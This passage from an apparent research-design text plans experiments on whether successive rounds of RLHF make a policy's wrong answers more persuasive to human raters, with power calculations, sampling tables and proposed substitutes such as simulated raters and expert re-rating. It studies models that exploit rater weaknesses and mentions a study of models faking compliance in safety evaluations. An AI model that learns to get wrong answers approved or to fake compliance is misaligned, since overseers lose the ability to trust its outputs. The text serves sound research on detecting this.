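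Matching on KL has limits. Wolf and colleagues grouped the results from all their seeds by KL and averaged within each group, so the high-KL groups contain only the runs that drifted that far. In later rounds, the continued policies may have no low-KL versions to compare. The experimenters should therefore compare arms only where their KL ranges overlap, and report how many runs reached each KL value. KL also adds up over the words of an answer, so a policy that writes longer answers can have a higher KL without changing more per word.

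### What to measure

The experiment has to measure correctness using a source that the raters lack, such as a full set of hidden unit tests or an answer key settled by readers with no time limit. The reward must not use this source either, or the models would be trained on the same measure the experiment uses to evaluate them.

The raters who give approval should have the same time limit, instructions and tools as the training raters, and should not know which arm produced an answer. It would help to include both raters who supplied training data and raters who didn't. If only the first group is fooled, the policy has learned those people's habits. Raters also need to judge correct answers, because otherwise a rater who approves everything looks the same as one who is easily fooled.

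The third outcome is the false positive rate on questions that every compared policy gets wrong, as in Wen and colleagues' study. Restricting to these questions creates a selection problem, because training affects which questions are in the set.

Suppose the one-round policy gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and the four-round policy gets 200 wrong, including 150 that the one-round policy also gets wrong.

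| Questions | One round: wrong answers accepted | Four rounds: wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Both policies wrong | 60 of 150 (40%) | 75 of 150 (50%) |
| Only this policy wrong | 30 of 150 (20%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| All of this policy's wrong answers | 90 of 300 (30%) | 105 of 200 (52.5%) |

The rise is 10 points on the shared questions and 22.5 on the full set. The shared set leaves out the four-round policy's new mistakes, which raters find hard to catch, and the old mistakes it no longer makes, which they caught easily. Part of the larger rise may only reflect harder questions, so neither number alone is the right measure.

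The problem gets worse with more arms. If four policies each get 30% of 1,000 questions wrong, all four could miss the same 300 questions if their mistakes coincide, or about 8 if their mistakes are independent. An arm's rate would also depend on which other arms were in the comparison. Two wrong answers to the same question may also not be equally wrong, since a program that fails one hidden test and a program that fails 25 both count as incorrect.

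The experimenters should therefore report the rate on questions shared by each pair of arms, the rate on all of each policy's wrong answers, and the number of accepted wrong answers per 100 questions. Wen and colleagues sampled questions in a way that makes it possible to calculate all three. They drew questions that their two policies both got right or both got wrong, plus 50 on which the policies differed, which is a small number for the cases where training changed the outcome. They then reweighted the verdicts to match the full set of questions.

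### How many judgements

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. For independent yes-or-no judgements it becomes

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

p₁ and p₂ are the false positive rates in the two arms, and n is the number of wrong answers that raters must judge in each arm. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of p₁ − p₂, at 80%.

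| False positive rates | Independent judgements | 20 judgements per rater | 50 judgements per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.0% and 65.1% | 63 | 123 | 217 |
| 40% and 50% | 384 | 749 | 1,325 |
| 40% and 45% | 1,529 | 2,982 | 5,275 |

The first row shows the rise that Wen and colleagues measured with their task-specific reading reward. Their roughly 100 shared wrong answers were enough to detect a rise that large, but a study of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Collecting 384 shared wrong answers takes 1,920 questions if all the compared policies get the same 20% of questions wrong, but a program can find the wrong answers before any rater starts work.

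The last two columns account for repeated judgements by the same rater. A lenient rater accepts more of everything, so 20 verdicts from one person carry less information than single verdicts from 20 people. If each rater judges m answers and the correlation between two verdicts by the same rater is ρ, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table assumes that ρ is 0.05 and that different raters judge each arm. With 10 raters per arm, the judgements in each arm can then never carry more information than 10/0.05 = 200 independent ones, so adding raters helps more than having each rater judge more answers.

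The experimenters would need to run a pilot to measure the correlation between judgements made by the same rater. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), where raters scored code against fixed criteria, the variance between raters was only 0.0014, against 2.80 for the remaining error. At that level, collecting 50 judgements per rater would raise the required number of judgements by about 2%. Raters probably differ more when they judge persuasive wrong answers in a hurry.

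If every rater judges answers from every arm, differences in leniency mostly cancel out, leaving the variation in how much more one arm fools some raters than others. Wen and colleagues tested for this by comparing each rater's error rate on the two policies. The p-value was 0.003 in both reading settings. In programming, which had only 10 raters, it was 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

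Judging the same questions in both arms also reduces the sample needed, because some questions are hard in both. If verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the sample needed falls from 384 to about 269. Questions that share a passage increase it. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error.

Simple formulas can't handle all of this at once. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend simulating the whole experiment beforehand, with raters and items that vary realistically. They found that the most common design at a 2019 language-processing conference, three raters and 100 items, couldn't, under typical conditions, reliably detect differences smaller than a fifth of the rating scale. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects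 Models*, advise at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments in which both people and items are samples. That number doesn't transfer directly to other kinds of experiment.

### Why small studies miss later rounds

The first round may have a large effect and later rounds small ones. If one round raised the false positive rate from 41% to 65% and three more raised it to 70%, a study would need about 63 wrong answers per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the first increase, and about 1,370 to have the same chance of detecting the second. With 63 per arm, it would detect the second increase only about 9% of the time and could easily report that later rounds make no difference.

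The few small studies that did find a difference would exaggerate it. With 63 per arm, the observed gap has to reach about 16 points to be significant, more than three times the true gap. About one significant result in 18 would also point in the wrong direction. Card and colleagues warn about both problems, which get worse if researchers publish only significant results.

Testing many pairs of arms also requires a stricter significance threshold. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed published scores for nine models on a benchmark of 14,042 questions. After he corrected for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant. Four arms at two sizes give 28 pairs, so the experimenters should choose a few comparisons in advance. With four planned comparisons, the strictest test needs about 546 wrong answers per arm instead of 384.

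A small study can miss a real effect, so a claim that refreshing makes no difference needs its own test. Before collecting data, the experimenters could declare that a gap under five points is too small to matter. They would then need roughly 1,700 independent judgements per arm to show that the true gap lies within that limit.

### Cheaper substitutes

Simulated raters avoid most of the cost of human raters, but the gold reward models in earlier simulations don't make the mistakes people make. Among published simulators, Wen and colleagues' two-test rule for programming comes closest to reproducing such mistakes, but they used it only as a fixed reward in a single run. Running all four arms with a simulated rater like this would show whether refreshing and restarting change how much a policy exploits a known human weakness.

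A simulator of human raters would not reveal new weaknesses, because it contains only the mistakes people made on answers they had already seen, while training searches for answers unlike those. The policy would also learn to exploit flaws in the simulator that real people don't share. Collecting new human verdicts after each round would show whether the simulator still predicts people's judgments.

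A simulator also has to represent differences between raters, which one fitted to the average rater would miss. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

In expert re-rating, specialists with enough time judge answers from saved versions of a real model, and the experimenters compare their verdicts with those of ordinary raters. Ziegler and colleagues did a small version of this when they checked the accuracy of 30 summaries per dataset. On Reddit posts, 26 of their copying policy's 30 summaries were accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 95%. This is precise enough to distinguish the policy from the imitating model, which scored 8, but not from a score of 22.

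Experts can judge answers to questions that have no answer key, but they can't establish why one round differs from the next, because a developer usually changes the prompts, raters and amount of data at the same time. Experts also disagree with each other, so a study that uses them has to measure how much. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found that most major RLHF papers give no figures for annotator agreement in their methods sections.

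If developers released a checkpoint, or saved version, from each round, outside researchers could hire their own raters to judge the checkpoints. A released starting policy helped Chandna and colleagues spot the habit of answering B. But the release did not include the code that trained that policy, so they had to write their own from the original team's description.

Existing studies of released checkpoints compare stages of training, such as imitation and preference training, rather than successive rounds of rating. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared six public checkpoints and found no significant difference in how often models faked compliance after preference training (p = 0.44). If three of the six had preference training and three did not, the rank test it used could not have given a p-value below 0.1, whatever the data.

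An open recipe may also use no new human ratings. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained its policy against an existing public reward model, using prompts from Anthropic's crowdworker data but not the crowdworkers' preferences in that training. Outsiders could measure how often the trained policy fools raters, but not how fresh ratings would have changed it.

### The records developers hold

Expert re-rating would be most useful on ratings that developers already have. It is the only one of the three substitutes that includes the judgments of production raters under production conditions, and it needs no new training. Experts would find stored pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong, then count how often the original rater chose the wrong one. If raters choose the wrong answer more often in later rounds, on prompts of similar difficulty, the policy's mistakes have become harder to catch.

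About 384 such pairs per round would be enough to detect a rise from 40% to 50% if the verdicts were independent. The experts would have to read more than that, because the same raters judge many pairs and because in some pairs both answers are right or both are wrong. Even so, they would need to read only a small fraction of a dataset like the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2.

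To measure the difference, a developer needs to have kept, for each comparison, the two answers, the rater's choice, how long the rater took, an anonymous rater identifier, the instructions raters had at the time and the policy version that wrote each answer. The developer also needs the pairs it filtered out before training, since dropping near-ties may remove the cases where raters struggled most. To match rounds on optimisation, researchers would also need each policy's KL divergence from its starting model and the reward model it was trained against.

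Developers also receive evidence after release, such as bug reports about code that a rater or user had approved. Linking those reports to the original approvals would reveal some mistakes that even experts reading the answer would miss.
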